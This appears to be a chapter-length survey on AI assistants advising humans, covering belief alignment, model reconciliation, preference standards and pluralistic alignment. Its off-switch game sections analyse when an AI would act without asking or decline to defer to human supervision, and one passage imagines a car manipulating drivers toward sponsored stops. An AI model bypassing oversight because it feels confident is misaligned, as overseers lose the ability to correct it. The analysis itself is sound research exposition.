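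### Why the best policy can be bad advice

Optimal advice can do harm even if the user never finds it strange or loses trust in the adviser. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows this with a task of at most two steps. Going left at the first step ends the task with a reward of 0.5. Going right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 and left earns −1, so the best policy is to go right twice.

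An inexperienced user goes left and gets 0.5, but would choose at random if they ever reached the second step. Suppose they follow each suggestion with probability α and otherwise do what they would have done alone. If the assistant suggests going right twice, the user reaches the second step with probability α. There they go right with probability α + (1 − α)/2, which makes the second step worth α on average. The whole task is then worth

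(1 − α)/2 + α².

This is more than 0.5 only if α is above one half. If the user follows a quarter of the suggestions, they average about 0.44 and would have been better off without the assistant. It has led them to a place where they need help but often don't take it. An assistant that accounted for this would suggest going left at the first step.

The harm comes from following some of the advice and ignoring the rest. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, consider a user who follows either all of the advice or none of it. The expected reward is then a weighted average of the rewards from the adviser's policy and the user's own, so the best policy is also the best advice, however rarely the user follows it. In the two-step task, a user who follows all of the advice with probability one quarter, and otherwise none of it, would average a reward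 of 0.625.

For users who decide separately about each suggestion, Dieckow and Murena build the chance of refusal into the transition model. If T is the real transition model and π_u is what the user does when left alone, the assistant plans with

T′(s′ | s, a) = α T(s′ | s, a) + (1 − α) Σ_{a′} π_u(a′ | s) T(s′ | s, a′).

Here a is the suggestion, and T′ gives the probability of each next state after the assistant makes it, whether or not the user follows it. An assistant that solves this problem never leaves the user worse off than they would be alone, if it has the right α and π_u. If it doesn't know them, it can infer them from the user's actions, much as the car did with its nine candidate drivers.

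In simulations, users walked across a grid towards a target while certain landmarks attracted or repelled them. Advice that took possible refusals into account led to higher and more consistent rewards than optimal advice, especially when users accepted few suggestions. Performance fell most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often users would accept. In a test with users who accepted at most 30% of suggestions, an assistant that had to learn about the user did as well as one that knew the user from the start.

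Dieckow and Murena allow the user to behave in ways that aren't optimal for any task model, which makes their approach more flexible than Çelikok and colleagues' rule, which is based on the user's own calculations. But once the car knows how the driver sees risk, Çelikok and colleagues' rule lets it predict how the driver will respond to a road it has never proposed, by working out what that road is worth in the driver's model.

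An assistant can sometimes help more by withholding advice. In another of Dieckow and Murena's simulations, users became less willing to accept suggestions over time, and the assistant learned to save its suggestions for the states where they mattered most. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested a related idea in a large experiment with people. Their system gave advice only when it was likely to help, and this improved people's decisions.

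In these models, a person who rejects a proposal does what they would have done if the machine had never made it. But real people may learn from advice they don't take. In Elmalech and colleagues' bidding game, when x was between 2 and 3, the suboptimal adviser recommended slightly less than 100, yet 16–30% of players went beyond its recommendation and made the best bid. Lee and Sinchaisri studied people managing a virtual kitchen with tips from an AI, and found that even those who rejected a tip could benefit, because it gave them something to focus on as they made sense of the task. Likewise, a driver who refuses the fast road may later reconsider how risky it is. A car that treats the driver's beliefs as fixed would then mispredict what the driver will allow the next day.

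## When human and machine disagree about the present state of the world

Two agents with the same goals and observations can still disagree about what to do because they draw different conclusions about the state they are in. In the commute example, a driver who underrates the radio is less sure of a reported jam than a car that uses the radio's true accuracy. Both still choose the back road, so the disagreement does no harm.

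In some tasks, the human and the machine can disagree about the present state of the world. Çelikok and colleagues call this the *belief alignment problem*. In their model, the human judges each of the machine's proposals from their own belief state, so they may override a good proposal until the two beliefs are close enough. The beliefs can differ because the human and the machine have different observation or transition models, or because one of them keeps track of the state badly, as a person does when they misplace their phone.

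### A rover with an underrated sensor

Their main example is a rover that collects good rocks and leaves bad ones. It knows where it is and where the rocks are, but not which rocks are good. It can measure any rock from anywhere, with no noise when it is on top of the rock and more noise the farther away it is.

Suppose a reading from the starting corner is right 95% of the time. The rover's model contains this figure, but its operator believes the figure is 55%. Both start with even odds that a rock is good. If an agent assumes an accuracy of q, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by q/(1 − q) for every "good" reading and divides them by the same number for every "bad" one. This number is 19 for the rover and 11/9, or about 1.22, for the operator. One good reading therefore takes the rover's belief to 0.95 and the operator's only to 0.55. For the operator to reach 0.95, which is odds of 19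 to 1, the readings must satisfy

(11/9)^n ≥ 19,

where n is the number of good readings minus the number of bad ones. The smallest such n is 15.

Bad readings work the same way in reverse, but unlike good readings they could save time, because the rover can skip a bad rock. Suppose visiting a rock takes a detour of 12 steps, plus one step to measure it there. The operator will let the rover skip the rock only when they are 95% sure it is bad. One bad reading makes the rover that sure, but the operator still needs bad readings to outnumber good ones by another 14. If the rock is bad, this takes about 16 more readings on average, since one in 20 will be wrong. Each reading takes one step, so convincing the operator would take about 16 steps and save only 13. Moving closer before measuring may not help either, because the operator distrusts every reading that the rover doesn't take on top of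 the rock.

The operator is this hard to persuade because they never revise their estimate of the sensor's accuracy. If the accuracy were 55%, the chance that 15 readings of the same rock would all agree would be only about 1 in 7,500. An operator who initially gave even a 10% chance to the accuracy being 95% would need only seven good readings in a row to become 95% sure that the rock was good. Çelikok and colleagues leave modelling people who learn in this way to future work.

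### What brings two beliefs together

To measure the gap between the beliefs, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(b_m ‖ b_h) = Σ_s b_m(s) log( b_m(s) / b_h(s) ),

which is zero when the beliefs are identical. Their Theorem 6.4 limits the expected gap after one more action and observation. It assumes that both agents have the right transition model and that the machine also has the right observation model. If K is the gap beforehand, then

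E[ KL(b′_m ‖ b′_h) ] ≤ (1 − α) K + 3κ√ε − ( κK / (√2 log(1/μ)) )².

- α is the *minimal mixing rate*, which measures how strongly the dynamics mix the states. It is 1 if the next state doesn't depend on the present one, and 0 if some two states never lead to the same next state.
- κ is the *value of observation*, from 0 if observations reveal nothing to 1 if they reveal the state. (The paper writes it as γ.)
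- ε limits how wrong the human's observation model is, again as a Kullback–Leibler divergence.
- μ is a lower limit on the probability that either belief gives to any state.

The gap between the human's and the machine's beliefs shrinks when the dynamics mix states together. Suppose a coin is in one of two boxes, and the machine gives the left box 95% while the human gives it 55%. If someone moves the coin to a box chosen at random, both beliefs become 50% and the gap disappears. If someone swaps the boxes instead, the machine gives 95% to the right box and the human gives it 55%, so they disagree as much as before. Çelikok and colleagues prove that deterministic, reversible dynamics always leave the gap unchanged. Such dynamics only relabel the states, and each probability moves with its state, so the sum in the divergence stays the same. A deterministic action that can't be undone, such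 as emptying both boxes into one bag, can close the gap.

The rover's actions never change the quality of a rock, so only measurements can bring the rover's and the operator's beliefs together. At first, measurements widen the gap, because the rover's belief changes much faster than the operator's. If both start at even odds, the gap rises from 0 to 0.41 after one reading and to 0.49 after two good readings in a row, then falls to about 0.05 after 15.

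The theorem allows for the rise in the gap but doesn't guarantee the fall. For readings from the corner, κ is 0.9 and ε is 0.41, so the second term is about 1.7, while the last term is at most κ²/2, or about 0.4. The theorem can guarantee that the next reading will narrow the gap only if the operator's model is already nearly right, with an assumed accuracy of at least about 89%.

(The theorem also needs a small repair. As printed, its last term uses the gap before the action takes effect. If the action mixes the states completely and the observation models agree, the limit then falls below zero, which is impossible. Using the gap after the action's effect solves this, and makes no difference for the rover.)

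Çelikok and colleagues describe this analysis as preliminary. The agents in their experiments could always observe the state, so the experiments did not test belief alignment, either in simulation or with people.

### Correcting the person's model

The rover could also tell the operator that the sensor is right 95% of the time. If the operator believes this, a single reading is enough.

*Assisted Perception* (2020) proposes correcting the user's beliefs without changing their model. An assistant infers how the user misinterprets observations, then shows a synthetic observation that leads them to the right belief. For example, the rover's display might show 15 good readings when the rover had taken only one. The operator would reach the right conclusion about this rock but would still be wrong about the sensor.

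Correcting the model itself is the aim of *model reconciliation*, which Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, introduced as a way for robots to explain their plans. The robot has a plan π* that is optimal in its own model, but the person's model is different, so the plan looks wrong to them. The robot searches for the smallest set of corrections that turns the person's model into a model M̂ in which

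C(π*, M̂) = min_π C(π, M̂),

where C is the cost of a plan. Every correction has to agree with the robot's own model.

In their example, a robot must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may fall over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. To carry a block, the robot plans to pick it up, tuck its arm, move and put the block down. A person who doesn't know about the danger thinks tucking is a wasted step. Telling the person only that the robot has to tuck its arm before moving is enough to make the plan look optimal.

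This explanation can stop working if the person later learns that the torso must be low too, but not that tucking lowers it. They will expect the robot to tuck and then crouch, and the plan will look wrong again. A more robust explanation includes two corrections, that the robot's torso must be low when it moves and that tucking the arm lowers it. With both, the plan still looks optimal whatever else the person learns about the robot's model.

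Chakraborti and colleagues tested the search on standard planning problems after randomly deleting parts of the simulated person's model. In four problems about planetary rovers, one or two corrections out of ten were enough, but in four logistics problems the robot had to mention four or five out of five. The search takes much longer as the models diverge. On four block-stacking problems, it took at most 19 seconds each when the models had three differences, but with ten differences, two of the problems took almost two hours each.

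The method assumes that the robot knows the person's model and that the person plans as well as the robot does. It also treats all corrections as equally useful. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that several explanations may tie for smallest, and that people value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory.

It also matters which of the person's models the robot corrects. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), the robot corrects the person's estimate of the robot's model, which can differ from the person's own model of the task. The operator might accept that the rover's plan makes sense for a 95% sensor but override it because they are still convinced that the sensor is worse than that.

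### How people use explanations

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, who invented the method, tested it on people a year later in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018). They used a mock rescue in which a robot inside a damaged building had an up-to-date map and its commander outside had an old one.

In one experiment, 22 people took the robot's role and explained its routes by marking changes on the commander's map. Twelve had to show that each route was the best, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimal. So people can produce minimal explanations, but may not do so without a reason to be brief. Many participants added written comments, such as comparisons with other routes, and they were less sure that map changes were sufficient than that they were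 necessary.

In another experiment, 27 people took the commander's role and judged whether the robot's routes were optimal or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who asked for an explanation usually judged the route correctly, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. However, the robot's map was always right and all its routes were workable, so the experiment can't show whether people would notice a bad explanation, or whether they would trust the robot less if they did.

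The robot can also avoid explaining by doing what the person expects, but this may be expensive:

| Robot's choice | Average number of corrections | Average cost of the route |
|---|---|---|
| Best route on its own map | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Best route on the commander's map | 0 | 16 |

Participants asked for explanations less often when the route was the best one on their own map, but they still asked for one about a third of the time. People don't plan perfectly, so even an expected route may need checking.

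The overview *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes model reconciliation as natural and effective for explaining classical planning problems, based on studies that used maps. In classical planning, each action's outcome is certain. Explaining a sensor's accuracy differs because the operator would also have to update a probability correctly.

### Estimating what a person wrongly believes about a room

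A robot has to estimate someone's beliefs before it can correct them. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that does this for the locations of objects in a house. The robot keeps one map of where it believes the objects are and another of where it thinks the person believes they are. Whenever it sees the person, it estimates the route they took since it last saw them and which objects they could have seen on the way. It then copies those objects' locations from the first map to the second.

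In the main test, a simulated person returns to a house where most of the objects have moved, and walks through the rooms while the robot follows. The robot estimated where the person believed each object to be, with an average error of about 0.36 metres. It then used a language model to decide which misplaced objects to mention when the person wanted to do a task such as cooking or laundry. With one prompt, 77% of the objects it chose were relevant, but it left out 59% of the relevant ones. With another, it left out only 14% of the relevant objects, but 44% of its choices were irrelevant.

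The simulated person noticed everything in view and updated their beliefs by the same method as the robot. Real people look at things without noticing them and forget what they have seen, so the errors would probably be larger. The researchers also ran the system on a real robot, but measured its accuracy only in simulation.

Language models can estimate such beliefs from a written account of events. Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, had models read everything that happened in a simulated household and then state where each person thought the objects were. To answer correctly, a model has to set aside facts that it has read but the person hasn't learned. These are the shares of correct answers:

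| Model | Person's belief is up to date | Person's belief is outdated | Person doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.9% | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92% | 88% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 64% | 48% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80% | 40% | 46% |

Claude's overall accuracy rose from 71% to 92% when the prompt listed which locations each person had seen or heard about. Much of its difficulty was therefore in working out who had learned what.

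Good estimates don't guarantee good decisions. In a second task, Yin and colleagues asked the models to schedule meetings as well as possible given what each participant knew about the others' calendars. On the cases that all the models completed, Claude got all 455 sets of beliefs right, but only 68% of its schedules were optimal.

A robot that knows about a false belief must also decide whether to mention it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue in *MindHelper* that the robot should step in only when the belief gets in the person's way. In their example, David doesn't know that his apple is now in the refrigerator. The robot does nothing until David looks for the apple and can't find it, and then fetches it for him. Minimal explanations similarly leave out every difference that doesn't affect how the plan looks.

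Zhang and colleagues tested nine existing models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in simulated homes. None stepped in at the right time in more than about 12% of the cases where someone needed help, and most hardly ever stepped in. A system that kept a separate table of each person's beliefs stepped in at the right time in 36% of cases. It completed 14% of its tasks with the table and none without it.

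### When the machine is the one that is wrong

Model reconciliation, as Chakraborti and colleagues first defined it, only changes the person's model, bringing it closer to the robot's. Suppose dust on the rover's sensor has reduced its accuracy from the corner to 55%, as the operator believes. The rover would still explain its plan by telling the operator that the accuracy is 95%, and might persuade them to give up a correct belief. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that the person could try to change the robot's model in response, but their method doesn't include this step.

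*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a dialogue that can change both the human's model and the robot's, because neither is likely to start with a complete one. The dialogue begins when the person interrupts or does something the robot's model didn't predict.

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for resolving disagreements between a user and a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that helps people with motor impairments. A user might ask why the arm can't pick up "the greenish cup". A language model compares the question with the robot's records to find the mismatch. The records may have no category for cups, omit this one because the robot didn't detect it, lack a way to grasp it, or wrongly require something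 else to happen first. The system doesn't need a full model of the user, because the question shows what the user expects.

The user can then object. If the robot has recorded the microwave as closed and the user replies that it is open, the system changes the record. If the robot hasn't detected the cup, the system may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, it adds the cup to its records and has the user steer the arm to the cup to show its position. Users can't teach the robot new skills or new kinds of object in this way.

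Besch and colleagues tested the system three times on each of 40 recorded situations. It correctly explained every case of an undetected object and 79% of the cases where the robot classified a condition for an action as unmet. Some errors came from the robot's vocabulary. For example, its records listed a kitchen cabinet under an IKEA product name, which the language model sometimes misinterpreted as a bag. Adding a short dictionary of such terms raised the 79% to 92%. The system's suggestions for fixing a failed detection were right 78% of the time. The researchers ran these tests themselves and have not yet done a user study.

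This system has the opposite weakness to the rover's explanation. If the user is wrong about the microwave, the robot replaces a correct record with a false one. A better response is to look for evidence that both sides would accept. The rover's operator already trusts measurements taken on top of a rock, so the rover could take ten readings of one rock from the corner and then drive over to check them. The chance that at least nine of the ten would be right is 91% if the sensor is 95% accurate, but only 2% if it is 55% accurate. The test takes ten readings and one trip, and its result applies to every other rock at a similar distance.

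## Who decides which behaviour is optimal

Driving to a rock can settle the disagreement between the rover's estimate of its sensor's accuracy and the operator's, because the sensor has a true accuracy that doesn't depend on either estimate. If two people disagree about whether a doughnut was worth stopping for, they have no similar fact to check. The objective task model covers both kinds of question, because it contains rewards and an optimality criterion as well as probabilities. Çelikok and colleagues describe its exact solution as the best behaviour possible.

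### What could make a task model objective

One view is that the objective task model is a fact about the task. This is plausible for a game with fixed rules, since a chess player who thinks checkmate is a draw is wrong. But even in chess, the rules may not fully determine which behaviour is optimal. A player who needs only a draw to win a tournament should avoid risks that a player who needs a win should take.

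On another view, the model records the judgement of whoever evaluates the behaviour. Researchers who run a simulation choose a standard and apply it to both the human and the machine. The standard may be a good one, but calling a choice a mistake then means only that it scores badly by the evaluator's standard. The evaluator also has to express that standard in terms of outcomes because, as the example of the two switches showed, no single reward for actions may suit both the user's picture of the task and the real task.

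When people's values conflict, there may be no settled judgement to record, in which case the objective task model is a fiction. Suppose a town can't agree how to weigh commuters' time against the safety of children who play near a road. An engineer can still pick a weight and calculate the best speed limit for it. This is useful for seeing what each weight would lead to, but it doesn't determine which limit is right.

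Each view can be correct about a different part of the same model. The chance of a jam on the motorway is a fact, but the value of a minute is a matter of judgement, and the town's residents may never agree on how much a quiet street matters.

### Was the doughnut a mistake?

A person asks a self-driving car for a vegan restaurant but takes the wheel near a doughnut shop. The person and the car differ only in their optimality criterion, the standard by which they judge behaviour, so no amount of data about the town can show which of them is right.

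Çelikok and colleagues describe the correct criterion inconsistently. When they define the objective task model, its criterion in this example is exponentially discounted, but when they report the experiment, it is the undiscounted sum of rewards. Both criteria favour the vegan restaurant on their small map, but they could favour different choices on a larger one. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10, the vegan meal is worth 20 and travelling carries no penalty. With a discount factor of 0.95, the vegan meal is better only if it is at most 13 steps further away than the doughnut. Under the undiscounted sum, it is better at any distance. Someone who stops for a doughnut when the restaurant is 14 steps further on therefore behaves optimally under the discounted criterion but makes a mistake under the undiscounted one.

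The map therefore can't make the stop a mistake. A better argument relies on the person's own judgement. In the paper's story, the person has asked for help with eating healthily, expects to resist the doughnuts, and regrets the stop afterwards. They favour the restaurant both before setting out and in hindsight, and prefer the doughnuts only when they are outside the shop.

That is a reasonable case for calling the stop a mistake, but it depends on the story. The simulated human has a discount curve and an override cost, and feels no regret. The same curve and cost would fit someone who set out for lunch, noticed the doughnuts and was glad to have stopped, so the machine would steer both people in the same way. A third person might care about both health and spontaneity without ranking them, and for that person there may be no correct criterion.

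### Nudging and the inner rational agent

Economists have long had a version of this argument in *behavioural welfare economics*, which asks what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008) makes the best-known case for intervening. A nudge presents options in a way that changes what people tend to choose, without forbidding anything or greatly changing the incentives. In their example, a cafeteria manager has to put some food first in the line, and customers take more of whatever comes first. Thaler and Sunstein argue that since no arrangement is neutral, the manager may as well choose one that makes customers better off by their own judgement.

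Çelikok and colleagues describe their machine as nudging people. They reject earlier proposals to help inconsistent planners by removing some of their options, because they consider this unsuitable for an AI. The detour around the doughnut shop leaves the doughnuts available, but it works partly because taking the wheel is a nuisance. It therefore resembles making unhealthy food harder to reach more than it resembles displaying healthy food first.

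"By their own judgement" is hard to apply because the customers' judgement changes with the arrangement. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) make this objection in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*. They argue that behavioural economists often picture a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts their choices. On this view, the economist's job is to work out what the inner agent wants. Infante and colleagues see no good evidence that people contain such an agent. Suppose a customer takes cake when cake comes first and fruit when fruit does. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, this customer might feel more like eating cake on seeing it first, and there would be no error to correct.

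The same objection applies to the model of the doughnut eater, which combines sensible rewards with a discount curve that leads the person astray. The machine's designer treats the rewards as what the person really wants, but the impatience may be as much a part of the person as the taste for vegan food.

The objection is weaker when someone has asked for help, because the machine can act on the request without a theory of an inner agent. It is also weaker when the problem is a false belief, because nobody has to decide which of the person's preferences are genuine in order to correct it. But if a machine can't tell whether a driver dreads accidents or overestimates the risk of them, it could overrule a value while appearing to correct a belief.

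### The last word and the first move

Under the override protocol, the human makes the final decision and, as Çelikok and colleagues point out, may even decide in advance to override every proposal. But the machine proposes first, and it chooses its proposals using its own rewards and optimality criterion.

A machine's rewards may serve somebody other than its user. Suppose a doughnut chain pays a carmaker to add a reward for stopping at its shops. The same algorithm would learn how much a driver must dislike a stop before overriding it, and would propose stops the driver dislikes slightly less than that. Making the car easy to override limits the harm, but doesn't ensure that the car serves the driver's interests.

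### Why a machine might let itself be switched off

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is designed to maximise a human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. The robot has a plan worth U to the human. It can carry out the plan immediately, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

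Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that U is 10 and a 40% chance that it is −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. A rational human who knows U will allow the plan only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general, the robot's incentive to wait for a rational human is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The robot's expected benefit from having the off switch is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is uncertain whether the plan is good or bad. The robot benefits because the human's decision to press the switch is evidence that the plan is bad. Under the override protocol, by contrast, the machine treats an override as evidence only of what the human will tolerate.

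The argument depends on the human being nearly rational. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e, which is better than acting only if e is below 0.4. If the robot is 95% sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so waiting is better only if e is below 0.05. When a good plan gains as much as a bad one loses, the robot should wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot's best guess.

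Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and find a similar trade-off. A robot that is certain of U has no reason to wait unless the human is perfectly rational. They accept that some people, such as a toddler riding alone to preschool in an automated car, shouldn't have an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, on the grounds that the original's assumptions about both are typically unrealistic.

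The game doesn't resolve the doughnut case. A robot that assumes its passenger is rational will take the stop as evidence that the passenger prefers doughnuts. A robot that treats steep discounting as an error may conclude that it should keep driving. Either way, the designer has already decided whether U should follow the passenger's preference outside the shop or their preference when they set out.

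### Deferring to someone with different beliefs

A perfectly rational person can also reject a good plan because of a false belief. The driver in the earlier example values the fast road at 4, when it is really worth 9.4, and the slow road at 8, so refusing the fast road is rational given those beliefs. A car that shares the driver's rewards and knows the true risk would gain the driver 1.4 by taking the fast road without asking. But a car with a mistaken estimate of the risk would be equally confident that it should not ask.

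In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) rework the off-switch game so that the robot learns the human's utility from stated preferences. They again find that a robot never has a reason to avoid a rational human's supervision. If the human makes errors, the robot will defer only if it is uncertain about the human's utility. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that used a single best estimate of the utility never deferred. Their result also assumes that asking the human has no downside. If it does have one, a robot that is certain of the human's utility won't defer even to a rational human.

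They then concede that differing beliefs undermine these guarantees. A person's preferred action depends on their beliefs as well as their tastes. A robot that learns someone's tastes perfectly but combines them with its own beliefs may still choose a different action from the one the person prefers. Benavoli and colleagues suggest analysing the person and the robot as a coalition whose members have different utilities, but leave this to future work.

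They credit the objection to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), whose result is in one way more surprising. In that game, the human is rational, and both sides start with the same beliefs and have the same goal. They come to differ only because each observes something the other doesn't. In one example, a person wants to delete some files, and an AI assistant has code that may delete them. The person observes which version of the operating system the computer has, and the assistant observes whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

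| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, more than any other arrangement. So under its best policy, the assistant sometimes acts without asking the person, even though the person is rational and their interests are completely shared.

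Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, it can make all the decisions without any loss. If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, the person could decide every case, and the average would rise to 2. With partial remedies, however, the assistant may defer less often under the best policy. This can happen when the person has more information, when the assistant has less, or when the two can communicate a limited amount.

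A full explanation can therefore give authority back to the human, but only if the human believes it. In this game the human would, because both players start from the same prior. The rover's operator might not believe it, because they distrust the sensor.

### Two owners with different beliefs

A machine may also have to serve several people. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two parties, such as a couple buying a household robot or two countries building a powerful AI system, who must agree on the machine's policy. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for the other, with each party judging the policies by its own beliefs.

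If the parties have the same beliefs, the machine can maximise a weighted sum of their utilities and keep the weights fixed. If their beliefs differ, Critch proves that fixed weights are not enough in general. After taking actions a and making observations o, a Pareto optimal machine must choose what to do next so as to maximise

w₁ P₁(o | a) E₁[U₁] + w₂ P₂(o | a) E₂[U₂].

The starting weights are w₁ and w₂. P₁(o | a) is the probability of the machine's observations under the first person's beliefs, and E₁[U₁] is how well that person would now expect to do. The machine evaluates each person's interests using that person's own beliefs, and it shifts weight towards whoever predicted its observations better.

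In Critch's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy. With equal starting weights, seeing a red cake changes the weights to 0.45 for Alice and 0.05 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 13.5, and splitting it scores 10.

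Critch compares this to settling a bet. Alice and Bob both agreed to it, each knowing what the other believed, which counts in its favour. But they can't both be right. If the true chance of red is q, Alice gets 30q on average and Bob gets 30(1 − q). Alice does better than by splitting only if q is above two thirds, and Bob only if q is below one third, so at least one of them always does worse on average. If red and green are equally likely, both do worse, averaging 15 each instead of 20. Whatever the value of q, together they average 30 instead of 40.

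The shift in weight can also outlast the bet. After three independent observations that each favour Alice's beliefs by nine to one, the ratio of the weights is 729 to 1. The robot would then serve Alice almost exclusively, even on matters unrelated to their disagreement. Because Bob was bad at predicting what the robot's sensors would detect, he would have lost nearly all his influence over it, even though he helped to buy it.

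The theorem doesn't show that this is fair. As Critch points out, a machine that ignores Bob from the start is also Pareto optimal. The starting weights have to come from bargaining, in which people may have reasons to misstate their beliefs. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and have chosen not to change their own. That is unrealistic if Alice knows that Bob has seen something she hasn't, because she should learn from him before betting against him.

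With only one owner, the rule is to serve that person according to their own beliefs. The car would take the slow road for the worried driver and give up the 1.4 it could have gained. This respects the driver's judgement more than planning around it would, but leaves the driver worse off as measured by the driver's own rewards.

Critch's proof also bears on what an objective task model could be for a group. A Pareto optimal machine behaves as if it were solving a single POMDP that starts with a hidden coin toss, which decides whether the world works as Alice believes and her utility should be maximised, or the same is true of Bob. Critch calls the coin a fiction, and neither Alice nor Bob believes in it, but every task model whose solution leaves them with no further bets to make includes it.

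### Standards other than preferences

Every standard so far has been based on somebody's preferences, and the standards differ in whose preferences they use, at what time and combined with which beliefs. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that preferences are an adequate standard. Expected utility theory explains how to satisfy preferences but not which ones are worth having. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, revise them as they learn, and sometimes can't rank two options.

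Tan and colleagues accept reward functions for narrow tasks, such as planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade time against comfort. For an assistant that helps someone with many things over a long period, they propose using the standard of a good assistant as the target instead. When a system affects several groups, they want those groups to negotiate its standards rather than have designers add up everyone's preferences.

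This suggests another way to handle the doughnut shop. A good assistant who knew that someone wanted to eat healthily might mention the shop before setting off and offer to avoid it. The assistant could do this without knowing the correct discount curve.

Defenders of preferences can reply that a machine should satisfy the preferences people would have if they were better informed. Tan and colleagues regard this as a partial solution. It deals with the driver who overestimates the risk of an accident, but it helps less when a person's wishes still conflict after they know all the facts.

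Another response keeps utilities but lets people decline to compare two options. Benavoli and colleagues take no position on the wider philosophical dispute, but they agree that preferences are often incomplete. They show that someone who has to choose between incomparable options may answer differently each time and so look irrational. A robot that is certain of this person's utility would have no reason to defer to them. If the person can say that the options are incomparable, the robot no longer treats them as irrational, and deferring is never worse than the alternatives.

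The standard of a good assistant is also difficult to apply, because people disagree about what good assistants do. A doctor might want the car to drive past the doughnut shop, while a friend might want it to stop. People who disagree about preferences can therefore end up disagreeing about roles instead. Tan and colleagues' proposal does narrow the disagreement, since the people concerned have to agree only on how one kind of system should behave, even if they still disagree about how to live.

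### Whose values a system serves

LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that it makes no sense to ask whether an AI system is aligned without asking for whom. The paper uses a framework from economics in which a *principal* delegates a task to an agent. Delegation can fail because the agent's objective doesn't match what the principal wants, because one of them lacks information the other has, or because several principals want different things. Solving one of these problems can make another worse. For example, consulting more people makes it harder to write an objective.

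LaCroix distinguishes *shareholders*, who build, deploy, use or profit from a system, from *stakeholders*, whom it affects. In predictive policing, for example, models trained on arrest records direct more police to areas that are already heavily policed. This leads to more arrests there, which seems to confirm the prediction. The residents are most affected and have the least power to correct the model. LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a matter of governance. Institutions have to determine who sets the objectives, how to evaluate the results, and how the people affected can challenge them.

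LaCroix predicts that alignment will become harder as systems become more general and affect more kinds of people, but presents this as a claim about the structure of the problem, not as a theorem. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a contrasting case. Its task is close to a game with fixed rules because the target is precise and few people have conflicting goals for it.

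LaCroix also argues that all humans share either no values or only values too abstract to guide a machine. Some researchers have responded to this problem by designing systems that preserve disagreement. *Jury learning*, for instance, models several evaluators separately instead of averaging their judgements. LaCroix welcomes such work but expects companies to keep favouring a single consistent answer unless institutions commit them to another approach.

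Some parts of a task model are the same for every principal. The motorway, for example, jams on 30% of days regardless of who is driving. But the commuting car's reward function counts only the driver's time, so it ignores the disturbance to people who live along the back road. When the radio reports a jam, the car takes that road because it saves the driver about nine minutes. If the disturbance to residents counted for more than those nine minutes, the best policy would be to stay on the motorway every day. A traffic survey could measure how many cars pass the houses, but the residents and drivers would still have to agree on how much weight to give the disturbance.
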